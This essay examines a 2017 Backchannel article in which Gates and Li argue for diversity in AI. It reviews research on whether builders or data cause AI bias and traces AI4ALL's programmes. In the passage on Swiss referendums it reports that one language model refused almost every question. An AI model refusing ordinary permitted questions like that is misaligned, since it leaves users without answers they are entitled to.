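# Jessi Hempel's 2017 article on Melinda Gates, Fei-Fei Li and diversity in AI, and what became of AI4ALL

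## The 2017 article and its argument

Jessi Hempel's article "Melinda Gates and Fei-Fei Li Want to Liberate AI from 'Guys With Hoodies'" appeared in the online technology magazine Backchannel on 4 May 2017. It records a conversation between Gates, a philanthropist and former Microsoft manager, and Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University and Google. They argued that the people building artificial intelligence were too alike, that their systems would be biased as a result, and that the bias would be very hard to remove later. To address this, they were launching AI4ALL, a US nonprofit that grew out of a Stanford summer camp and aimed to bring a wider range of people into building AI.

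Li directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018 and spent a sabbatical in 2017 and 2018 as a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, which sells computing to other firms. Ferriss's podcast transcript, *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*, gives both sets of dates. Researchers knew her best for ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that made rapid progress in image recognition possible.

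Gates, who has gone by Melinda French Gates since she and Bill Gates separated in 2021, earned a degree in computer science and economics at Duke University. She joined Microsoft in 1987 to develop multimedia products and left in 1996 as a general manager. From 2000 she co-chaired the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and in 2015 she founded Pivotal Ventures, a separate organisation concerned with women and families in the United States. She met Li in the autumn of 2016 and then coordinated early funding for what became AI4ALL, according to *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019), a news item from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Gates and Li therefore already had a remedy under way when they gave their diagnosis in the article. This is a reason to check the diagnosis and the remedy separately, though not a reason to disbelieve them.

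According to Adweek, the journalist Steven Levy and the publishing platform Medium founded Backchannel in 2014. Condé Nast bought it in June 2016 and grouped it with Wired and Ars Technica, and Hempel moved from Wired to oversee its editorial side. The article is now on Wired's website, which is why some later references credit Wired.

This account of the conversation relies on passages that other websites quoted. The designer Josh Clark's blog post of 28 June 2017, *Melinda Gates and Fei-Fei Li Want to Liberate AI*, has the fullest extracts. GenderAvenger reproduces the opening under the same title, and AI4ALL reprinted Gates's main warning when it announced gifts from her and from the family of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

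### What Gates and Li said

Hempel begins with the AI workforce: "Too many of the people creating it share a similar background." She reports that Li considers this a crisis. Speaking as an educator, a mother and a woman of color, Li said she was increasingly worried, because AI was about to change humanity enormously and "we're missing a whole generation of diverse technologists and leaders". In the passages that others quoted, Li talks about the people missing from the field, and Gates makes the prediction about machines.

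Gates said that without women and people of color at the table, "we will bias systems". She specified that they should be "real technologists doing the real work". She warned that reversing the damage "a decade or two from now" would be "so much more difficult, if not close to impossible".

In Clark's remaining quotations, Gates is encouraging. "You can learn AI," she said, and she advised anyone interested to find someone who could explain it. She thought that people who hear a famous technologist talk about AI conclude that "only he could do it", and she told them they were wrong. Li made the same point years later in Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*, an interview about her memoir, where she said, "Anyone could be an AI leader." She added that she did not have the typical "tech bro" profile.

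The phrase in the headline appears to be Gates's own; Stanford HAI attributes a slightly different version to her, "guys in hoodies". It describes people by sex and clothing. By 2017 the hoodie was a stock image of the young startup programmer, so the phrase also suggests age and office culture. It doesn't mention ethnicity, which Gates raised in the conversation, or class, country or employer. The phrase doesn't describe a woman from a rich family who studied at Stanford and works at Google, but she may still share most of her colleagues' assumptions about who will use a product and how.

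Two later papers supply some of what the phrase omits. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that white men from high-income countries are over-represented even among researchers who study fairness in healthcare AI, especially as first and last authors, who usually get the most credit. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), a study of unequal access to computing power in AI research, cites evidence that gender diversity is lower in firms than in academia, and adds that elite universities also have serious diversity problems.

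### Four separate claims

The argument is persuasive partly because it runs together several statements that could be true or false independently. Gates and Li did not set them out as a list, but four can be drawn from what they said and did:

1. The AI workforce is homogeneous. The people who build AI share much the same sex, ethnicity, education and background.
2. This homogeneity makes AI systems biased, in the sense that their errors or outputs systematically disadvantage some groups of people.
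3. Correcting the bias a decade or two later will be close to impossible.
4. Education programmes can change who makes up the workforce.

A head count can settle the claim about the workforce, but not the others. If the workforce is homogeneous but the bias in its systems comes from somewhere else, there is still a good case for hiring more women, since these are well-paid and influential jobs, but nobody should expect the hiring to fix a face-recognition system. If homogeneity does cause bias, but engineers can easily fix the bias once someone complains, the harm in the meantime is still real, but Gates's argument loses its urgency.

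Her forecast for a decade or two after 2017, meaning 2027 to 2037, ranges from the modest "so much more difficult" to the drastic "close to impossible." The difficulty also depends on what would need reversing. A company can retrain or withdraw a single biased product, but it is harder to change an industry that has hired from the same circles for twenty years, or a component that thousands of products share. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* gives some support to the worry about shared components, observing that common databases, benchmarks, code libraries and large general-purpose models give AI systems an increasingly global reach. Both faults in these components and repairs to them can therefore spread widely.

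As for education, "You can learn AI" is about ability, which is only one of the things that decide who ends up in a job. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes technical and social filters through which the field recognises expertise. Professors want graduate students who will be productive quickly, and companies want engineers who can already code. Many women and members of minorities, however, either never meet the culture that prepares people for AI research or are actively discouraged from it. (Two research assistants from outside computer science declined to edit the paper because of its formatting requirements.) A summer course can address lack of exposure, but it can do much less about discouragement, which may continue at university and at work. In *Nature* in 2020, Li and Tess Posner of AI4ALL wrote that change starts with early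 education and has to extend to power within academia, the work culture of researchers and the gatekeeping of research publishing.

### How a narrow workforce could bias a system

The argument depends mostly on the claim that when the builders are similar to one another, their systems will be biased, but the quoted passages do not explain how this happens. It can happen in at least four ways, which differ in how much they depend on who the builders are.

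One route is the choice of problem. People tend to work on difficulties they have met, so a narrow group may never attempt some useful systems. *The De-democratization of AI* cites research that found a correlation between the diversity of inventors and the diversity of inventions, though it concerns inventions in general. A small example from AI is Stephanie Tena-Meza, a graduate of the Stanford camp. According to Stanford HAI, she grew up in a farming community where she had seen agricultural and pesticide runoff damage the water supply, and at the camp she worked with mentors on using AI to measure water quality in the Colorado River. A team of Stanford men might have had the same idea, but it is easy to see why she did. This route leads to neglect more than to biased systems in the sense above, because the systems that exist may work equally well for everyone even if some groups lack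 systems they need.

The choice of data is the route people mention most often. Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data, rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Training typically adjusts the system to reduce its average error over those examples. A group that supplies few of them has little influence on the average, so the system can serve that group badly with almost no effect on its average error. *The De-democratization of AI* reports the argument that researchers who lack diverse perspectives and knowledge of the field of application build datasets in which minorities barely appear, and that their models then reproduce the existing bias.

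This account is plausible, but the link between the builders and the gaps in their data is weaker than it seems. Many teams use a dataset that somebody else assembled, and a mixed team that does so inherits its gaps. The labels may also come from other people. Li's ImageNet project, for example, recruited workers to label images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. And a team of similar men who know about the problem can gather balanced examples.

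The next step, testing, can miss bias. Suppose a face-recognition system is tested on photographs that show light-skinned people 95% of the time and dark-skinned people 5% of the time, and it errs on 2% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%. A developer who looks only at that figure may well release the system. The failure shows up only if someone calculates the rate for each group. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), which collects warning signs of bias from practitioners, one participant says that if testing includes no analysis of fairness, and the company has no policy against biased software, "evaluating the solution becomes challenging".

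This route depends least on who the builders are. A rule that every test must report results by group works whoever runs the test. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* treats a homogeneous team and developers' failure to consider the diversity of the people who will use a system or feel its effects as separate human warning signs. A team can have either problem without the other. The practitioners say that narrow, unquestioned perspectives on homogeneous teams allow bias to go unnoticed and pass into later stages of the work. Their testimony does not measure how often this happens.

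The identity of the builders matters most directly in the last route, noticing a fault. Developers constantly try out their own products, and someone whose face or voice the product handles badly will find out without a formal test. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* cites the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar for the view that a lack of diversity makes it more likely that nobody will notice potential harms until products are on the market. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* says it is "hard to imagine" racial bias in image detection surviving until release if many of the developers and testers had been black, though this is a judgement not based on an experiment. It also cites a 2019 figure of 2.5% for the black share of Google's workforce, which covers the whole company rather than its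 AI teams. The same passage warns that diversity alone is not a universal fix. Someone also has to act on a fault once it is noticed, so a junior engineer who spots one needs a manager who will delay the launch.

### Hempel's later profile and Clark's response

Hempel returned to the subject in November 2018 with a profile of Li for Wired, *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity* (Hempel, 2018). Its introductory lines describe the trouble with AI: "The biases of its creators are getting hard-coded into its future." They add that Li plans to fix this by rebooting the field she helped to invent. In the opening of the 2017 article, the problem was that the creators had similar backgrounds, while eighteen months later it is what their biases do to the technology. Gates had said that systems *would* become biased under certain conditions, but the profile's introduction presents this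 as already happening and attributes the claim to no one. "Hard-coded" is also an odd word for systems that learn from data. It suggests that the creators write their prejudices in directly, although bias can enter through data, testing and what creators fail to notice because of inattention, without any prejudice.

Li had put the underlying premise more carefully a few months before, at a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees on 26 June 2018 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Li wrote in *House Science Committee Testimony* that there is "nothing 'artificial' about AI", because people inspire and create it, and it affects people. Hardly anyone would dispute this premise, which makes human choices responsible for how AI turns out but leaves open how far those choices vary with sex or ethnicity.

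In June 2017, Clark called the interview wonderful and agreed that the field needs every perspective it can get. But he also brought in a different view from Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who then directed interaction and experience research at the chipmaker Intel. She had asked for "more philosophers and psychologists and poets and artists", along with politicians, social scientists and art critics, in the conversation about AI. Bell was not responding to Gates and Li, since Webb (2016) published her remark in *Genevieve Bell on bringing more people into the AI conversation* on 20 December 2016, more than four months before Hempel's article.

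The longer version of her interview, O'Reilly's *Genevieve Bell on moving from human computer interactions to human computer relationships*, makes the difference clearer. Bell worried that AI would become a conversation among technologists about "speeds and feeds". She said that machine learning relies heavily on normal examples, and that every choice of examples involves a judgement about what is normal, which routinely excludes women. She suggested starting with the outliers instead of the center, and drawing on feminist theory and critical race theory to do so.

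Gates wanted different people working as engineers, while Bell wanted people from other professions in the discussion. Either proposal can easily be met without the other. A team of women with identical computer science degrees would satisfy Gates's condition on sex without bringing in another profession, and a male philosopher from the same university as the engineers would bring in another profession without changing who the engineers are. Clark reasonably treats the proposals as complementary, but they call for different programmes. A camp that teaches girls to build AI systems serves Gates's aim, but it serves Bell's only if some of them take the subject into other fields. Stanford HAI reported in 2019 that graduates of the Stanford camp had begun to do this in medicine, environmental work, art and dance.

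## Experiments and audits: does it matter who builds an AI system?

Gates's case for hiring different engineers assumes that they would build different systems. Researchers often contrast this explanation, "biased programmers", with "biased data", the view that a system learns its faults from its training examples and that almost any competent engineer using those examples would reproduce them. Both explanations can be true, but a company that blames its programmers should change whom it hires, while one that blames its data should collect better data.

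### An experiment with 400 engineers

The most direct test is an experiment at Columbia University, reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the biographical details in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The scores came from an OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's true result and could measure each program's errors. About 80% of the engineers were on a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers with more experience.

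The researchers assigned the engineers at random to one of four conditions:

1. Biased training data, drawn from an unrepresentative sample of people.
2. Representative training data.
3. The biased data, plus a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The biased data and the reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

*Biased Programmers or Biased Data* (2020), a shorter account of the experiment, calls the biased sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. If such a sample contains few high-scoring women, for example, a program trained on it will tend to predict low scores for women. To check for this, the researchers also tested each program on pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex.

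Biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary gives this share but not how much bias fell overall, so it is better evidence of which cause matters more than of how much bias a company could remove. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice and wrote worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder.

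The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers wrote less biased code. This counts against the simplest version of Gates's claim, that women write fairer programs. The evidence is weaker for black and Latino engineers than for women. Women made up 29% of the engineers, but only about 5% were black or Latino, which is roughly 20 people spread over four conditions. A real difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

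The engineers' sex did matter when programs were combined. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, whereas a woman's program was just as accurate but its errors were uncorrelated with a man's, so combining the two added information. For example, if an applicant's true score is 250, two men's programs might predict 262 and 258, and a woman's 240. The men's predictions average 260, which is 10 points too high. Averaging 262 and 240 gives 251, only 1 point too high, although the woman's program was no more accurate than the men's were on average.

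If two programs each have a typical error of 10 points, and each program's errors average out to zero, the typical error of their average is 10 × √((1 + r) / 2), where r is the correlation between their errors. This is 9.5 points when r is 0.8, so the second program hardly helps, and 7.1 points when r is zero.

This is a good argument for using mixed teams to improve accuracy, but averaging cancels only the errors that differ between programs. If both programs underestimate women by 6 points on average, so does their combination. Cowgill and colleagues did not find that women's programs were less biased, so there is no reason to expect that adding one would remove the bias. VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* contradicts its own headline by reporting that individually everyone was more or less equally biased.

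The experiment's main strength is random assignment, which separates the effect of the data from the effect of the person. But the design also removed most of the ways a builder's identity might matter, because the researchers chose the problem, supplied the data and ran the tests, and no engineer had to live with the finished program. The experiment tested only how people write code with a dataset they are given. In a company, engineers often choose the dataset too, and the experiment did not test whether a mixed team would have been quicker to reject the convenient one.

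### Face analysis before and after an audit

An audit of an AI system already on sale can show that it fails some people, but usually cannot show why, because the auditor does not see the training data or the meetings where someone approved the release.

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial programs that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. It grouped the faces by sex and by skin type, using a scale that dermatologists approve, and found that the programs did worst on darker-skinned women. It also examined two collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A company that tested its product on either could miss a serious fault. However, these were not the companies' own training sets, so the figures make biased data a plausible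 explanation for the programs' errors but don't prove it.

The audit also offers some support for the idea that people notice faults that affect them. Buolamwini and Gebru are both black women, and they looked for a failure that the companies had either missed or tolerated. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, and Microsoft was one of the companies they tested. Still, they found the fault as auditors, not as members of the product teams, which suggests that outsiders with the right experience can do some of what Gates wanted from insiders.

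A follow-up audit bears on Gates's warning that bias would become close to impossible to reverse. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test after the first audit's results were published. Within seven months of the first audit, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm behind Face++ had all released updates, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates fell much less, by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, compared with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

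A company doesn't replace its engineers in seven months, so the workforces that repaired the faulty products were probably much the same as those that had released them. They needed someone to point out the problem and a reason to act. This counts against the claims that only different builders can produce fair systems and that bias soon becomes permanent.

The comparison has limits. Nobody chose at random which companies to name, and Amazon and Kairos had not been tested before, so we don't know whether they were also improving. The named companies knew which benchmark they had done badly on and could have worked on that one specifically. This was also an easy kind of reversal, because each company updated one product to fix one measurable fault.

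### Face recognition by developer's country

In December 2019 the US standards institute NIST published a much larger test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It ran 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. These algorithms decide whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different job from that of the programs in *Gender Shades*. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited studies like *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition.

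A recognition algorithm can make two kinds of error. In a false negative, it fails to match two photographs of the same person, so a phone might not unlock for its owner. In a false positive, it matches photographs of two different people, which can let in an impostor or lead to a false accusation. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100.

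On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were generally most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. But some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This seems to fit what Gates and Li would predict, that Chinese engineers would build systems that work for Chinese people.

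A developer's country affects both who builds an algorithm and which photographs are used to train it. A firm in China probably employs mostly Chinese engineers, and it also has easy access to large numbers of Chinese photographs. Separating these effects would require testing algorithms that Chinese engineers trained mostly on European faces and algorithms that European engineers trained mostly on Chinese faces. The results would show whether accuracy depended on the photographs or the engineers. NIST tested algorithms as developers submitted them, so it had no such comparison. Grother and colleagues treat location as a stand-in for the racial make-up of the training data, which fits the Columbia result, but they say they did not analyse cause and effect.

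Builders may still matter because they choose the data. A Chinese team, for example, might use Chinese photographs because they are the easiest to get. But that choice would depend on where the team works and what data it can obtain, rather than on its members' ethnicity. A Chinese engineer in California may well use the same photographs as her colleagues.

NIST's results offer evidence both for and against the claim about reversal. Some developers, including the French company Idemia, submitted database-search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so the technology did not have to produce large gaps. But NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one matching algorithms their results by demographic group since 2017, and most algorithms still showed differences two years later. Grother and colleagues suggest this was because developers who took part in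 NIST's tests mainly had an incentive to reduce false negatives overall. The companies in *Gender Shades* faced bad publicity about one particular gap, and they closed much of it quickly.

### Language models and their makers' countries

Since 2024, researchers have asked a similar question about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can rarely find out who worked on a model, so they usually compare models from companies in different countries.

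Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, then had each model judge, in a fresh conversation, how favourable its own description was. They did this in up to six languages per model. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, human rights and minorities, and Russian models to those associated with Russia and the Soviet Union. US models answering in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did.

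The title goes further than the study's design supports. Buyl and colleagues knew where each company was based but did not measure its employees' views, and they acknowledge that they did not identify what caused the differences between models. In their comparison of Chinese and US models, the language differs as well as the maker. They also found a wide gap among US models, with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite ends of the range. Both companies recruit from much the same pool of American engineers, so company policy is a more likely explanation for that gap than the engineers' backgrounds.

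Later studies have mostly found that the maker's country matters less. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires about moral values to ten Chinese and ten US models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On one questionnaire the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, but this difference was about a tenth the size of the lean shared by all the models. On the other, the two groups of models did not detectably differ. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, moved the answers only a little closer to those of Chinese people. The result is striking because the Chinese government requires the country's models to embody socialist values. One plausible reason for the American lean is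 that companies everywhere train their models on much the same internet text, a good deal of it in English.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar result using a Swiss questionnaire that helps voters choose a party. The 66 models he tested, from five countries, clustered on the centre-left, and country of origin did not predict a model's position (p = 0.872, meaning chance could easily produce differences this large between countries). On average, leading models agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians from the same party did. He then asked nine of the models to vote on real Swiss referendums. One refused almost every question, and most of the others agreed most closely with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's apparent politics therefore depends heavily on the test, which is a reason for caution about every study in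 this group.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which tested behaviour rather than opinion, supports the same conclusion. The researchers sent 12 US and 12 Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the people involved. Contrary to their expectation, national bias did not follow the developer's country. Both US and Chinese models were somewhat more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. The biases were small. Swapping the US and Chinese sides of a request changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

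The main recent evidence on the other side comes from Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026). To build a chatbot, companies first train a base model on an enormous amount of text. They then adjust its behaviour with selected examples, human ratings and other methods, a stage called post-training. Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with their finished versions. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.

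Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. The seventh may already have had some post-training. After post-training, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The fourth, Yi, moved slightly against China. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

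Seven models is a very small sample. If each had moved in a random direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight, although a test that also considers the size of the changes gives a more convincing result (p = 0.032). The models themselves were also small, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. As for the title, post-training uses data too, so the finding suggests that the bias likely comes from a later stage, but doesn't show that people rather than data are responsible. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell which step produced the change, or whether anyone intended it. But companies make many deliberate choices during post-training about how their models should behave, so it is a reasonable place to look for the builders' influence.

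None of these studies tests the kind of diversity that Gates and Li had in mind. They compare models by the country of the company that built them, so they cannot show whether having more women on a company's staff changes its models.

### The people who rate a model's answers

Post-training offers a more direct way to study people's influence, because companies often pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce more of what they liked. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

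The researchers then kept the starting models the same and varied the people, training separate copies on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and black participants. Who gave the ratings made a measurable difference. Copies trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were higher for copies trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and on white participants' ratings than on black participants'. Each gap was between 3 and 5 percentage points, and the pattern held across seven kinds of model.

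The direction of the difference is harder to interpret. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, and its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If black and white participants have different ideas of what an emotionally aware answer is, a lower score for the models trained on black participants' ratings may only mean that GPT-4o-mini's scoring is closer to the white participants' idea. Members of the same group also often disagreed with one another.

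Raters do not always divide along these lines. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports about 23,000 judgements in which people chose the better of two actions in a described situation. Their tendency to favour actions that showed a given trait was much the same across all the demographic groups recorded. Perhaps sex and ethnicity matter more when people judge insults and stereotypes about gender than when they judge everyday conduct, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

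Raters are also not the "real technologists" whom Gates wanted to see. A company could diversify its raters without diversifying its engineers, or the reverse. Engineers also decide how to use the ratings, and in Ali and colleagues' experiment that decision made more than twice as much difference as the raters' sex. Training on women's rather than men's ratings lowered a model's toxicity score by 0.035. Compared with an untrained model, keeping every rating lowered the score by 0.242 and training on the majority's verdict lowered it by 0.158, a difference of 0.084. A majority vote can also cancel the benefit of a mixed panel, because if two raters find an answer harmless and a third finds it insulting, the answer is recorded as harmless and the objection is left out of the training data.

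## What AI4ALL did and what its records show

Gates and Li wanted to make the AI workforce more diverse through education. AI4ALL runs pipeline programmes, which try to change a workforce by teaching and encouraging people before they enter it. The first was a summer camp at Stanford in 2015, two years before AI4ALL existed.

### The Stanford camp

Li founded the camp, SAILORS, with Olga Russakovsky, a researcher in her laboratory, and Rick Sommer, who ran Stanford's courses for school pupils. The camp was free, lasted two weeks and took 24 girls, aged around 15, who were about to start tenth grade. Li told The Stanford Daily that it was based on the hypothesis that "a humanistic mission statement would attract more diverse students" (*Artificial intelligence camp bridges STEM gender gap*, 2016).

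The girls therefore worked on problems with an obvious benefit to other people. One group wrote a program to tell from video whether a doctor had used the hand sanitiser before entering a hospital room. Another sorted tweets from Hurricane Sandy to find requests for food. A third used genetic data to distinguish tumours from healthy tissue, and a fourth programmed small robotic cars to follow roads without colliding. The girls also had lectures by professors, and sessions on teamwork and on how to respond to slights at work.

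The organisers, including all three founders, evaluated the first camp themselves. They surveyed the 24 girls before and after it, using a scale from 1 to 5, and published the results in *Towards More Gender Diversity in CS through an Artificial Intelligence Summer Program* (Vachovsky, Wu and colleagues, 2016). The girls' average rating of how likely they were to have a career in AI rose from 3.50 to 4.08, and their confidence that they could succeed in AI rose from 4.17 to 4.50. The largest change, from 3.08 to 3.92, was in whether they knew girls they felt comfortable asking for help with computer science. Their interest in learning about AI and doing research in it already averaged 4.71 before the camp and barely changed.

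These changes are too consistent to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group, and two weeks at any well-run science camp might have made the girls more confident. The surveys were not anonymous and the staff had discussed some of the camp's goals with the girls, so the girls may have given the answers they thought the staff wanted. A survey on the last day also can't show what anyone went on to study.

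There was also a selection effect, meaning the results partly reflected who took part rather than what the programme did. The organisers chose the 24 from 213 applicants, partly for their marks in maths and science and their enthusiasm for AI. All had some programming experience. Before the camp began, they rated their chance of majoring in computer science at 4.29 out of 5.

The first camp gave Li's hypothesis little support on ethnicity and income. About 75% of applicants were Asian, and Vachovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the camp did not reach low-income, African American or Latino students. Their recruiting may explain this better than the mission statement does, because they mostly emailed local teachers and pupils who had applied to Stanford camps before. A proper test would advertise the same camp in two ways, one stressing its benefit to humanity and the other its technical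 content, and compare who applied. The camp did later draw girls from a wider area. All but two of the first group lived in California, while the 2016 group came from 20 states and three countries.

### Growth to 16 universities

AI4ALL began in March 2017, with the technology investor Rab Govil on its founding board. Gates funded it through Pivotal Ventures, and Jensen and Lori Huang through their foundation. Nextgov's *The Future of AI Depends on High-School Girls* (2018) also lists the software company Autodesk among the early funders. Tess Posner, who had worked on diversity in the digital economy, became chief executive in June 2017.

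When AI4ALL announced the gifts from Gates and the Huangs, it planned to start programmes at other universities for high-school pupils, make grants for community outreach, and mentor graduates to encourage them to stay in AI. The University of California, Berkeley, opened a camp similar to Stanford's in 2017. By September 2020 there were programmes at 16 universities, each taking 20 to 30 pupils, according to Stanford HAI's *AI4ALL* (2020). The camps were no longer only for girls, and also sought pupils who were from under-represented ethnic groups or poorer families, or who were gay, transgender or non-binary. About 500 people had graduated nationally, 134 of them from Stanford.

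Stanford HAI also reported that 85% of graduates had chosen or intended to study computer science at university. The figure is weak evidence of what the camps achieved, because nearly all of the first group of girls at Stanford had expected to study computer science before they arrived. To measure the camps' effect, AI4ALL would have to know how many similar pupils chose the subject without attending one.

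In 2019 AI4ALL released a free AI curriculum for high-school teachers, which more than 4,500 teachers and students have used. In 2020 it started College Pathways, its first programme for undergraduates, which grew from two partner universities to 16 in three years. AI4ALL's *Our Story* adds that each student it taught directly went on to teach an average of 13 others, but doesn't explain how AI4ALL calculated that number.

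AI4ALL's totals also need careful reading. When AI4ALL (2025) announced a grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, it said it had "reached" over 7,500 students and given deep training to more than 2,000 people at the start of their careers. A year later, its board wrote in a message listed on AI4ALL's *News and Stories* that the organisation had "trained" more than 8,000. That figure evidently includes many people who had much less contact with AI4ALL than a student on a 20-week course.

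### The cuts of 2022

Posner left at the end of 2021 to pursue a career in music. Emily Reid, who had run the high-school curriculum, succeeded her in April 2022. Late that year Reid laid off seven full-time employees, about 38% of the staff, and suspended all the high-school programmes, including the summer camps. In *Changes at AI4ALL*, she explained that layoffs and tighter budgets at the organisation's funders had affected its finances. She chose to focus on helping college students from "historically excluded groups" find internships and research posts in AI.

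This decision changed the kind of help AI4ALL offered as well as its scale. A camp for 15-year-olds may interest someone in AI who would never have considered it, whereas an undergraduate who applies for help with an AI internship has already considered it and has usually taken some of the necessary courses. A college programme can improve her chances of getting a job in AI, and do so sooner than a camp could, but it does less to increase the number of people who want to work in AI.

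Some of the camps continued without national support. At the University of Washington, the Taskar Center for Accessible Technology's *UW AI4ALL* became a free, research-based course that prioritises including students with disabilities, and it was running again in autumn 2026. Boston University's *BU AI4ALL* lists a camp for young women scheduled for July 2024. The University of California, San Francisco, still runs a free summer programme in AI and medicine, and in 2026 it took 12 of 41 applicants from three of the city's high schools (UCSF, 2026). The university's departments and donors pay for part of the programme, which also lists AI4ALL among its partners and sponsors.

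The original Stanford camp also continued, but it changed. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI4ALL* describes a two-week online course in 2025 that cost $4,000, with financial aid for families who could show need. The course still aimed to increase inclusion in AI, but it considered "all applicants equally" and was no longer restricted to girls.

### Ignite

In early 2024 AI4ALL launched Ignite, a free online programme for undergraduates. Students spend 13 weeks building an AI project in a team, then seven weeks preparing for job applications and technical interviews. AI4ALL's *Building Pathways to AI Careers* (2025) describes Ignite as "tailored for" black, Latino, Indigenous, female and non-binary students. AI4ALL taught a total of 402 students through Ignite and College Pathways in the 2023–24 academic year.

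Reid left in early 2025, and Posner returned as interim chief executive from February to September. Bo Young Lee, who had been Uber's first chief diversity and inclusion officer, took over in October.

Google.org gave AI4ALL $2 million in 2025. It first said the money would pay for a council of university teachers, who would write guidance on teaching AI, and a series of private dinners for senior people in the field. In its next annual report, AI4ALL said the gift would also help it expand teaching and mentoring. That autumn it accepted 800 students for Ignite and put 600 on a waiting list.

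The annual report, AI4ALL's *From Access to Advancement* (2026), covers July 2024 to December 2025. In those 18 months AI4ALL received 3,092 applications, accepted 1,504 and put 604 on the waiting list. Of the accepted students, 59% were women or non-binary, 55% were black, Latino or Indigenous, and 25% were in both groups. So 89% (59 + 55 − 25) belonged to at least one of the groups AI4ALL wanted to reach. SAILORS had failed to recruit black and Latino pupils in 2015, and Ignite did much better on this measure.

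However, only 38.3% of the autumn 2024 group completed their project, compared with 72.9% in summer 2025. AI4ALL attributes the rise to improvements in how students joined and used the course. Those may well have helped, but students also have fewer other classes in summer. Comparing one autumn with the next would have separated the two explanations better, but AI4ALL made Ignite summer-only from 2026.

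One student's account bears on whether it matters who builds AI. Fernando Peralta Castro's team wanted to detect Parkinson's disease from changes in people's voices, and it took longer than other teams to choose a dataset because it wanted one with enough diversity. The Columbia experiment did not test how people choose datasets. Peralta Castro said the programme had made him ask whether a model had "seen data from multiple groups of people". If so, his training led him to look for diverse data, and it might do the same for engineers of any background.

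### Internships

AI4ALL reports that 152 of the 233 former Ignite students who answered a survey (65%) got internships after the programme. It doesn't say how many people it asked.

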